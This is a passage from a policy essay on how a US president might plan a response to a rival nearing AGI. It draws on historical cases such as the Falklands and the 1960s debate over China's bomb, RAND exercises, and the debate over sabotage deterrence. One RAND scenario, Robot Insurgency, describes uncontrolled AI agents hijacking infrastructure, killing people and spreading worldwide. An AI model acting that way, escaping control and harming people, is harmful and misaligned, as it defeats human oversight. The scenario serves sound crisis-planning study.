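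Nearly all the ships Leach was offering were ready for some other purpose. A group of destroyers and frigates exercising near Gibraltar turned south. The main landing force, 3 Commando Brigade, had trained to defend Norway against the Soviet Union, which prepared it fairly well for the cold, wet, treeless Falklands. The government requisitioned merchant ships, including the liner *Canberra*. Dockers loaded stores in whatever order they arrived, so crews had to re-sort them at Ascension Island, roughly halfway to the Falklands.

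The long voyage to the Falklands gave the staff time to write the plan they lacked, while American diplomats looked for a settlement. British troops landed at San Carlos on 21 May, 49 days after the invasion. Thatcher could order the fleet to sail before deciding whether to land troops, just as Kennedy could move aircraft to Florida in 1962 without bombing Cuba.

But seven weeks was too short to replace missing equipment. The Royal Navy had given up its airborne early-warning radar when it retired its last large carrier in the late 1970s, so its ships had little warning of low-flying aircraft. An Argentine missile hit the destroyer *Sheffield* on 4 May and killed 20 men. Engineers fitted a radar to two Sea King helicopters in about 11 weeks, which was quick work, but the helicopters reached the South Atlantic after Argentina had surrendered.

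### China's bomb, 1961–64

Bush and Thatcher were responding to attacks. In the early 1960s the United States faced a situation closer to the one a president would face if a rival neared AGI. China, a hostile power, was secretly developing a nuclear weapon, and nobody knew when it would be ready. According to one of his advisers, Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the decade. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later wrote that the White House had only talked about preventive action, but *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to show that several offices had worked on it.

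#### Who wrote the options

The earliest proposals came from the State Department's Policy Planning Council, and none of them involved force. In September 1961 its director, George McGhee, suggested encouraging India to test a bomb before China did, so that the first Asian country to do so would be non-communist. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, because he saw no way out once the United States started helping other countries go nuclear. A year later he approved a propaganda campaign to play down the Chinese programme. One aim was to make people ask, when China did test a bomb, why it had taken so long.

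In February 1963, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to press China into signing a nuclear test ban. Their answer of 29 April was more a list of options than a plan. It included sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on the nuclear sites, and the use of one tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target. General Curtis LeMay, signing as acting chairman, called the use of overt force "unrealistic". He thought that nothing would make China keep the agreement even if it signed, and that air strikes might lead to a wider war unless the Soviet Union cooperated.

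Kennedy and his aides therefore sought Moscow's help. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, drafted a sequence of steps that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint US-Soviet air strikes. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and told Harriman that countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest and that China would become more restrained once it had them.

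On 31 July William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior Pentagon official, asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to damage and delay the programme with conventional air attacks. The Chiefs took until mid-December to finish it. The plan needed so many sorties that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites. The civilians apparently ignored that suggestion.

By then the CIA was studying a much smaller operation. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and proposed that his commandos attack the sites if the Americans supplied transport and technical help. CIA officials told him the plan was feasible. Kennedy, who wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, deep inside China, without being shot down. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, and Chiang still agreed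 to set up a joint planning group.

These offices did not always know of one another's work. In November 1963 General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told his colleagues, including LeMay, that no one had written about how to prevent or delay the Chinese bomb. LeMay had signed a study on that subject in April. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, suggest that Taylor may not have known about it.

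#### Robert Johnson's case against an attack

Until late 1963, no civilian office had examined in detail whether an attack was worth making. Walt Rostow, who now ran the Policy Planning Council, gave the job to Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on his staff. Johnson had already written a long study of what a Chinese bomb would change, and he thought it would change less than Kennedy feared. American forces could reach China, but China would not be able to reach the United States for a long time. China would risk its own destruction if it used a nuclear weapon first, so it would probably do so only if the mainland was under serious attack. Its neighbours might become more accommodating, but the United States could counter that with promises of help and enough conventional forces to back them.

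*An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson, 1964) then examined the options one at a time. An American air attack could put the two known production sites, at Baotou and Lanzhou, out of action without nuclear weapons, though destroying them for good would take a heavy bombardment. Taiwan had no suitable bombers, and nobody would believe it had acted alone if the Americans lent it some. The CIA had no agents near the sites. An airdropped team of a hundred men might overwhelm the guards at one plant and wreck key equipment before the Chinese killed them all. Every other plant would then tighten its security, so several teams would have to strike at almost the same moment. If the Chinese kept quiet and patched up the roof, analysts might not be able to tell from photographs whether the raid had worked.

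Robert Johnson estimated that an attack would delay China's nuclear program by four or five years at best. The president would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. To stop China for longer, the United States would have to destroy its research laboratories, which are hard to identify from the air, and probably kill its scientists. American officials had also spent two years telling Asia that a Chinese bomb would not matter much, so it would be hard to justify starting a war over one. Johnson concluded that the threat did not justify great political damage or high military risks. If anyone did act, he preferred a covert raid, ideally in response to Chinese aggression.

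His paper went to the White House in April 1964 as the broad consensus of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency. Henry Rowen, the Pentagon official who had helped Kaysen with his plan for a smaller nuclear strike in 1961, argued the opposite at a planners' lunch on 17 September. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff recorded Rowen's argument in a memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*.

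Rowen thought his colleagues were looking only a year or two ahead. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb 15 years earlier, and its growth had transformed American strategy and budgets. He thought China might have crude intercontinental missiles in 15 years and India could go nuclear in about a year. He believed that a limited air attack could destroy both plants and gain two to five years, and that if the attack was secret, China might prefer not to mention it. Johnson answered that China was far behind where the Soviet Union had been, that countries such as Israel would want the bomb whatever happened to China's, and that repeating the attack would be very difficult. Rowen cheerfully admitted that he had assumed the best about the attack and the worst about China.

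Both men were partly right. China did not become noticeably more aggressive after its test, as Burr and Richelson point out, and it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also fired an intercontinental missile over its full range in 1980, almost exactly when Rowen had predicted. India did not test a nuclear device until 1974.

#### The decision of September 1964

By the time Rowen spoke, the president had already decided. On 15 September Rusk, McCone, McGeorge Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara met for lunch and agreed that they would rather let the test happen than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". If war with China broke out for some other reason, they might attack the nuclear sites. They also wanted to approach the Soviets again. President Lyndon Johnson approved this the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy in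 effect that he took a Chinese bomb for granted.

McCone's record of the lunch shows how little Rusk expected to do. McCone wanted to send a U-2 over the test site at Lop Nur. Rusk replied that he had no great need to know the date of the test, because he could think of no political action he would take if he knew it.

An attack that week on the two known plants, at Baotou and Lanzhou, would have come too late to stop the first test. The Chinese had assembled the explosive, with its nuclear core, on 19 August. American analysts did not know this, because they had assumed since 1960 that China's first bomb would use plutonium. They wrongly believed that Baotou contained a plutonium reactor and that Lanzhou, which had been producing highly enriched uranium since January, was unfinished. On 26 August the intelligence agencies estimated that the test would not come before the end of the year.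 On 15 October CIA scientists moved the date forward to some time in the next six to eight months, and China exploded a uranium bomb the following day.

Even a flawless commando raid on Baotou, the site Kennedy had asked about, would have wrecked a plant that made uranium compounds and fuel components but left the main source of bomb material running. The known options depended on a mistaken guess about plutonium, and two outside physicists had told the CIA it was wrong.

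The lack of a plan probably did not affect President Johnson's decision. The Joint Chiefs had finished their air plan nine months before, and he preferred not to use it. He was campaigning as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Robert Johnson's analysis supported the same choice, and Rusk had sent the president a short summary of it in the spring, but nobody knows how much it influenced him. It is less clear whether the lack of a plan affected Kennedy, who was much keener on stopping China and died a few weeks before the Chiefs delivered theirs. He had worried about the Chinese bomb since 1961, yet the Pentagon did not ask for an attack plan until the summer of 1963.

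### Fordow and the 2026 war

At Fordow, by contrast, the United States had begun studying the site and developing a bomb for it some 15 years before a president ordered the strike. The planners still had to improvise in 2025, because the Iranians had covered the ventilation shafts with concrete in the days before the strike, as General Caine told reporters. The planners used the first bomb at each shaft to break the concrete cap and sent later bombs down the shaft. They could make this last-minute change because they knew exactly where the shafts were and what lay underneath, whereas in 1964 the Americans did not know what Baotou made.

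That preparation left open Robert Johnson's question of what happens when the delay runs out. Within a year the United States was at war with Iran again. The origin of the plans for that operation, Epic Fury, is much harder to establish. Hegseth's boast about its lethality does not show who drafted the options, which ones President Trump rejected, or how old the plans were. The staff very likely reused target files, crews and procedures from June 2025, but that is an inference from how staffs usually work.

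### What improvised options are made of

| Case | What was missing | Who supplied the first options | Time taken | What they were built from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2001 | a suitable plan, nearby bases | Joint Chiefs and CIA | 26 days to the first strikes | older strike plans, CIA contacts with Afghan commanders |
| Falklands, 1982 | a plan for retaking the islands | Royal Navy | 3 days to sailing, 49 to the landing | ships on exercise, a brigade trained for Norway, merchant ships |
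| China, 1961–64 | an attack plan, sound intelligence | State Department, then Joint Chiefs and CIA | about 4½ months for the air plan, never used | conventional bombing, Taiwan's commandos |
| Fordow, 2009–25 | a weapon, knowledge of the site | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | about 15 years | existing bombers, a purpose-built bomb |

People who have to improvise mostly use what they already have. The CIA proposed fighting through its Afghan contacts, and the navy proposed sending a fleet. Taiwan's leaders proposed another landing on the mainland, where they regularly sent teams, often with almost no chance of survival. These choices are reasonable, since a leader with a few weeks has little else to work with. But the resulting plan tends to have the weaknesses of the resources it relies on, as with the militias at Tora Bora and the fleet that lacked early-warning radar.

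The first organization with a workable proposal also tends to gain influence. Leach and Tenet each spoke to a leader who badly wanted to act and had just heard that acting would be slow or impossible. Once they had made specific proposals, doubters had to argue against them, usually without an alternative of their own. The organization that made the proposal then got a large part in carrying it out. Still, Thatcher and Bush might well have found some other way to fight, so an early proposal probably affects how a determined leader acts more than whether he or she acts.

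Proposing military action early did not always persuade the government to take it. Wolfowitz argued for attacking Iraq at the first Camp David session and lost. The Joint Chiefs had a list of ways to coerce China a year before Robert Johnson finished his paper, but LeMay himself advised against using overt force. Johnson commanded no forces and finished later, but he may have had more effect than any of the planners because he asked whether attacking China was worthwhile, a question hardly anyone else in the government had answered in writing. Komer saw the importance of that question as early as November 1963, when he told McGeorge Bundy that if China was going to be cautious, the United States had less reason to attack it.

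These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. If a leader asks for an option, is told there is none and drops the matter, historians may never notice. The cases also differ in how much pressure the planners were under. Officers and spies prepared the war in Afghanistan in under four weeks while the president waited, but the Joint Chiefs took more than four months over an air plan for China that no one had said was urgent.

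## What options would a president have if a rival were about to reach AGI?

No US plan for responding to a rival on the verge of AGI has come to light, though a classified one may exist. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, urged policymakers to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That advice is only weak evidence that no plan exists, because outside analysts would not have seen a secret plan and armed forces also run exercises on finished plans.

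Parts of a plan probably exist already. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and a military cyber command needs little excuse to prepare attacks on them, because this is their ordinary work. If so, a cyberattack may be the option closest to ready, whether or not it is a good one. The CIA's Afghan contacts in 2001 and the Royal Navy's ships in 1982 gave plans that used them the same advantage over ideas that nobody had started to prepare.

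### Why it is hard to write a plan

Planners need to know what event they are planning for, but nobody has defined AGI precisely enough for that. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) notes that some definitions require an AI to do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others stress how quickly it could become superhuman. A system might meet one definition long before the other. An order to act when a rival is a month from AGI therefore gives an intelligence officer nothing definite to look for. CNAS treats a rival on the cusp of AGI as a distinct phase of the competition, but warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved.

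Even with a clear definition, the United States would have to know what was happening inside the rival's laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a government may miss the signs of a breakthrough, or may mistake normal activity for one and attack without cause.

An alarm could easily be false, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any given quarter that the rival is about to succeed. Analysts raise the alarm in 80 percent of the quarters when the rival is about to succeed and in 10 percent of the quarters when it isn't. When an alarm comes, the probability that it is genuine is (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 30 percent. A president who attacked at every alarm would be wrong about seven times in ten, and would still miss one real breakthrough in five. Analysts could reduce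 false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they would miss more breakthroughs or report them later.

An attack might also wreck the data centre where an AI model was trained but leave the model intact, and the president might not find out for months. Unlike an enrichment plant, which is hard to replace, a trained model is a set of computer files, and its owners can keep copies elsewhere. Losing the data centre would still set them back, because they would need a great many chips to run the model on a large scale.

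The hardest question is whether it matters who reaches AGI first. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND told senators AGI "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" through the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon". CNAS is more doubtful, arguing that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost compared with other ways of getting them, and might not always succeed. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon in putting AI to use, which wouldn't end when someone reached AGI. Another RAND paper suggests that a country that loses the race to AGI could pull ahead later if it copes better with accidents and disruption.

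If reaching AGI first brings a lasting and decisive lead, waiting could be a grave mistake. If the lead is brief or small, a president has little reason to risk a war over it. Nobody has built AGI, so no past case can show how large or lasting the lead would be.

US planners could also misjudge what the rival wants. CNAS found that AGI was moving up Beijing's AI priorities but did not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. Officers who had planned for a Chinese sprint to AGI might mistake a large programme with a different purpose for that sprint.

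### What happened in RAND's exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are the closest thing to a public test of how American officials might handle such a crisis. Their scenarios include Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise. RAND's Rich Girven says the team ran 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, for more than 1,400 player-hours. That is 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

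The players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They hear a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options proposed by their imaginary staffs, and recommend a response to the president. Then the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

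#### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game called Two Moonshots. The players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American company claims that it has crossed a performance threshold for AGI and asks the government for support.

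The players spent much of the discussion on whether the claims were true. China's timetable was based on an assumption about how much progress was possible in a year, and the company was asking the government to accept the company's own test of success. The players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and judge how long a lead would last.

Players split over what a lead would mean. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China's work or speed up America's, while those more concerned about unsafe AI were more willing to trade some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal processes. Such a response could stop short of an attack, and many players proposed helping American companies by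 investing money, relaxing energy regulations or giving them access to sensitive government data.

In the normal process, lawyers, diplomats and technical experts review a proposal and can object to it. A president who believes that only weeks remain has the strongest reason to skip these reviews. But that belief may rest on a doubtful definition of AGI or a poor estimate of China's progress, and the reviews would be most useful for checking those two things.

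The players also chose from courses of action written by the exercises' designers, whereas in a real crisis the departments would draft them. In Robot Insurgency, RAND made small changes to the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, and it planned to use more carefully developed ones later. The exercises can therefore show how people react to a given list and what they find missing from it, but not what the Pentagon or the CIA would each propose or leave out.

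Two hours is also very short. Kennedy was ready to bomb Cuba on the first day of the missile crisis and chose a blockade on the fifth. A group that discusses two crises in one afternoon gives its first reactions, which are worth knowing but may differ from what the same people would recommend after a week.

#### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency begins with a huge cyberattack that takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world. Smith and colleagues ran it four times in 2025 with 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. One session had 11 analysts and one official.

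The crisis shows what can happen when leaders must choose a response before they know the cause, although it differs from a rival's breakthrough. The players wanted to mobilize quickly if China had launched the attack, to forestall further Chinese action around Taiwan. But if an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought the United States could hardly do both. A president who mobilized against China when an AI was responsible might alienate the government whose help mattered most.

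The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also asked for a detailed plan, written before any such crisis, for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. They thought the United States had neither worked out such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing opened in advance, because they doubted anyone could set up international cooperation in the time available.

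Many of the participants knew current policy well, so their complaint deserves some weight. But RAND had asked them what plans and capabilities they lacked, and people who have just lost control of a fictional crisis are likely to say they needed a plan. No one has yet tested whether a plan would have improved their decisions. RAND intends to give some future groups ready-made plans to criticize.

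### Threatening to sabotage the rival's project

The best-known proposal for stopping a rival is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The paper focuses less on AGI than on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state would threaten its rivals' survival whether it controlled such a system or lost control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage any bid for dominance, and each state, knowing this, would hesitate to make one.

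"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. All the attacks on the ladder would be preventive, like the strike on Fordow. The paper recommends that governments explain the ladder to one another beforehand, so that the lower steps serve as warnings. It also calls for more openness about what happens inside data centres and for building them far from cities. It argues that the threat of sabotage already exists and that these measures would make it less likely to start a war.

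RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticized the proposal within days or weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr later restated the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doesn't think the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a capable state could easily disrupt the most advanced projects, and that protecting them would be slow and would make their owners less competitive.

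Both could be right, since stopping one leading project for a few months is much easier than crippling a country's whole AI industry. But stopping one project would only delay the rival, and the president would then have to decide whether to attack again when the rival was on guard. Robert Johnson had the same worry in 1964 about attacking China's nuclear sites.

#### Would the threat deter anyone?

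Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives the rival little incentive to stop. If it obeys, it gives up its programme, which is the same thing it would lose if it refused and the sabotage worked, so it may as well continue.

The argument depends on whether sabotage costs the rival anything more than the programme. Suppose success is worth V to the rival, sabotage stops the programme with probability p, and a sabotaged programme brings an extra loss of D. Counting a voluntary halt as zero, the rival does better to continue if:

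(1 − p) × V > p × D

If D is zero, even sabotage that works 99 percent of the time gives the rival no reason to stop. With V at 100 and p at 0.9, the rival continues unless D is above about 11. D could include the money already spent, the humiliation, and the danger of a wider war. But a threat of wider war also frightens the side making it, so the rival may not believe a threat large enough to deter it.

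Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would help even if the rival continued its project. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods if those attracted milder threats. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least learn how determined it was. These benefits are real, though smaller than the benefit of deterring the project.

#### When would a state act?

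Deterrence usually requires a red line, a forbidden action that both sides can recognize. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* treats a clearly communicated red line as one condition of successful deterrence and concludes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in its present form does not meet all the conditions. Peter Wildeford makes a similar criticism in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence.

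Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too empty a term to serve as a threshold. They propose watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. This is more specific, but a foreign intelligence service would still have to distinguish full automation from very heavy use of AI by human researchers. They also argue that a red line can be somewhat vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that line.

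The power grid comparison is weaker than it seems. Both the attacker and the victim know when a power grid is being attacked, but a laboratory could gradually automate its research without anyone deciding to cross a line, and its government might learn of it no sooner than a foreign spy. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuous talks between governments, which would reduce this danger but make the system depend heavily on diplomacy.

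Experts also disagree about how much time a president would have. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months or years. With only days or weeks, a president could use only options that forces had already prepared and perhaps somebody had already authorized, whereas months or years would allow several rounds of warnings and talks.

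Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They are probably right that fear and bad intelligence would exist anyway, but a standing policy of sabotage would add to the danger by giving each side forces prepared to act on its fear. A sabotage plan that works only before a breakthrough would also put pressure on leaders to act early, as the plan to seize Liège did in 1914.

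### Preparing to come second

A president could also prepare the country to cope if a rival reached AGI first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry harder to knock out and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they improve, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. They hope that a rival would then gain less from attacking, and that American leaders would keep more choices however AGI arrived.

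Mazarr calls his own version Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, although he admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work. The United States would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep investing in AI, and protect society with stronger infrastructure, better cybersecurity and disaster recovery plans. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would give one country absolute dominance.

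Mazarr's proposal is safer than MAIM if he is right about the pace of change. If he is wrong, backup power stations and good cybersecurity might not help much against a rival whose AI was designing new weapons faster than anybody could counter them. Mazarr thinks his strategy has "shock absorbers" even for a more sudden change, but they have limits. Frelinger and Mueller's approach also relies on developing countermeasures in time. Resilience still has an advantage over sabotage, because much of it would be useful against ordinary hackers, accidents and terrorists even if AGI never came.

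The two approaches conflict over data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to destroy it in a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In their view, hardening combined with a refusal to be open or negotiate would confirm hostile intentions. If Washington adopted Mazarr's strategy while Beijing thought along the lines of MAIM, Chinese officials could see American engineers moving chips to a protected site for defence and mistake this for preparations for a sprint. If both sides concealed their infrastructure, each would also know less about the other, and Mazarr's strategy relies on good intelligence.

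### Talking to the rival

Diplomacy is part of every proposal. CNAS wants channels for discussing AI, including AGI, with both allies and China. It says prospects for talks have improved since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

In a crisis, a president with a channel to Beijing could ask what a suspicious programme was for, explain which activity alarmed Washington, or offer to slow an American project in return for a Chinese delay. But diplomats can use a channel quickly only if there are already people on the other end who know the subject and can speak for their government. A channel also takes time to set up, as the players in Robot Insurgency recognized.

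Agreeing to halt would be much harder than starting a conversation. The two sides would have to decide what to stop, and each would then have to find out whether the other had stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja think the possibility of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, while Mazarr expects threats to encourage secrecy and make inspections harder to get. The Cuban missile crisis offers some support for each view. Kennedy obtained a settlement while preparing an attack, but he could count missile sites from the air and check that they were gone.

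### What could be ready in time

The table gives rough judgements about what each response would require. The president could combine several of them.

| Response | What has to exist beforehand | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up American AI work | chips, electricity, data, arrangements with companies | may be too slow, and may alarm the rival |
| Agree on limits | a working channel, a way to check compliance | little trust, no agreed threshold |
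| Sabotage or a cyberattack | good intelligence, prepared capabilities | may only delay the project, and may escalate |
| Strike on data centres | known targets, forces in reach, readiness for war | war with a nuclear power, surviving copies |
| Ride it out | years of spending on protection and backups | may not be enough against a decisive lead |
| Copy or steal the result | spies, and engineers who can use what they obtain | the rival keeps its head start |

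CNAS recommends preparing for the last of these in case China gets AGI first. It also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds, which would help with every row of the table.

The less violent responses may take the longest to prepare. Building spare infrastructure takes years, and agreeing on inspections probably takes just as long, whereas a cyber unit might already have something it could adapt. If Washington does little before the crisis and then learns that a rival is six months from AGI, it will be too late for the protective measures but perhaps not for the hostile ones. Like some leaders in 1914, the president could then sincerely say that there was no moderate alternative, even though one had been available several years earlier.

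### The case for and against a ready plan

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that leaders often see a trend coming but fail to plan for its worst form, as with the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Smith and colleagues think the government will probably make most of its AGI policy in response to particular crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for laws passed in advance to cover. If they are right, preparation is most valuable before anyone agrees on what AGI is.

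Writing a plan before a crisis would save time and could expose a bad idea while it was still easy to drop. Planners would have to say how long they expected an attack to delay the rival, what the United States would do with that time, and how anyone would know the attack had worked. Even Curtis LeMay, after looking at the options against China's nuclear programme, advised against overt force. A president who first asked these questions during a crisis might get answers from the same people who were recommending the attack.

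But a finished plan might settle too early when to act. Planners need a condition for starting, and they would be tempted to choose something measurable, such as the size of a data centre or a test score. Years later, officials might treat that number as the danger itself, even if better AI methods had made it meaningless. AI develops quickly, so a plan could go out of date between annual reviews.

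Preparations could also alarm the rival. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, starts from the expectation that the race will intensify as the technology gets closer. A leaked strike plan would intensify it further, and Beijing might write a similar plan or begin hiding its projects. The United States has particular reason to worry about such a response, because an American company could be the first to credibly claim AGI, as in the second half of Two Moonshots. China's leaders would then be considering how to stop it.

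Secrecy would limit the alarm, but it would also defeat the purpose of MAIM, which relies on rivals knowing the escalation ladder in advance. The government would have to decide whether it wanted a plan to deter a rival or to surprise one. A single document could not do both well, because the government would have to reveal part of the plan to deter a rival but keep it hidden to achieve surprise.

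A detailed plan can make an attack look easier than it is. It specifies the number of targets and the hour of each step, but can include much less about what the rival will do the following week. It can also leave out targets nobody has found, as the 90 percent estimate for the Cuban missiles did. For an AI project, those could be hidden copies of a model.

On balance, these arguments favour substantial preparation, but not a strike plan tied to a fixed definition of AGI. Verifying technical claims, talking to Beijing and protecting infrastructure would be useful under nearly every account of how AGI might arrive. An attack also needs study, if only because a frightened president will ask about it, but the study should cover the second month after an attack as fully as the first day, and should leave the president to decide whether to launch one.

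The exercise that CNAS proposes would be a good start, provided it doesn't assume that the United States will intervene. Some groups could receive a staff's list of options, while others write their own from the same intelligence. If the two kinds of group made different recommendations, officials would have some evidence of how much the list had influenced the results.

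## Who would write the options for a rival's AGI breakthrough?

If a president asked tomorrow for ways to respond to a rival close to AGI, the first draft would probably come from whichever organization had already worked on a similar problem. For a war, a combatant command normally writes that draft. For AGI, Congress and the White House have assigned parts of the preparation to a Pentagon committee and a presidential task force. No public document directs either of them to draft options for stopping a rival before it succeeds.

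### How the Pentagon makes a war plan

Title 10 of the US Code, the federal law on the armed forces, divides contingency planning among four officials. Under section 113, the secretary of defense issues written guidance for contingency plans, including the forces that planners may count on. The secretary needs the president's approval and must consult the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Section 134 assigns the under secretary of defense for policy, a civilian, to help write the guidance and review the plans. Under section 153, the chairman arranges for plans that follow the guidance to be prepared and reviewed. Under section 164, producing these plans is one of a combatant commander's main duties.

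Joint Publication 5-0, the planning manual that all the services share, describes the steps. The chairman turns the guidance into assignments, each requiring a particular commander to plan for a particular situation. The commander's staff works out what the assignment requires, drafts several courses of action, tests them against the enemy's likely reactions and compares the results. The commander chooses one, and the staff develops it. Some plans are only outlines, while the most detailed list which units move, in what order and on which days.

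Senior civilians can intervene before the staff finishes the plan. At "in-progress reviews", the commander explains the plan's assumptions and main choices to the secretary or the under secretary for policy, who can ask for changes. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman, also sends the draft to the services and the other commands. Transportation Command, for example, might reply that it has too few tankers. The secretary, or an official acting for him, then approves the plan. For a large operation, the process often takes a year or more.

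A single sentence in the guidance can decide what kind of plan the military writes. An instruction to "be ready to stop China's AGI programme" would probably go to Indo-Pacific Command, which is responsible for operations around China, and its staff would start by listing data centres. An instruction to "be ready to protect the country if China gets AGI first" might go to Cyber Command and to Northern Command, which defends North America, and their staffs would start with American networks and power stations. The president approves the guidance but may never read the plan, so the most important civilian decision could be the wording of that sentence, two years before the crisis.

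In a crisis, the same steps can take days or hours. The chairman sends the commander a warning order that describes the situation and asks for courses of action. The commander compares a few and recommends one. The chairman and the secretary take the recommendation to the president, usually after officials from several departments have discussed it in a National Security Council committee. Once the president has decided, the chairman passes the secretary's order to the commander. Officials can combine these steps or give orders by telephone and write them down later.

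The shortened process saves time mostly by cutting review. Transportation Command may get an hour to comment on a draft that it would normally study for weeks. A staff in a hurry therefore has good reason to start from a plan that other commands have already checked, even one meant for a different purpose. For a crisis over a Chinese AI project, the nearest finished plan might be one for a war over Taiwan.

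#### The separate route for covert action

A covert action is an operation abroad in which the US government means to hide its role. Under section 3093 of title 50, the president must find in writing that the action supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. The president normally has to inform the intelligence committees of Congress, but in extraordinary circumstances can inform only eight congressional leaders. The CIA usually drafts and carries out the operation. Nothing requires a combatant command to write the plan or the other commands to comment on it, so fewer people are in a position to leak it or to point out a mistake.

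A cyberattack could follow either route. Section 394 of title 10 classifies secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which the covert action law exempts. Cyber Command might therefore not need a written finding to secretly damage a Chinese laboratory's computers, but the CIA would. Officials who expected one route's reviewers to object could propose the other route.

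### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress came closest to making the Pentagon responsible for AGI in section 1535 of the defence act for 2026. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it. The other named members include the deputies of the service chiefs, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller, and the chief digital and AI officer.

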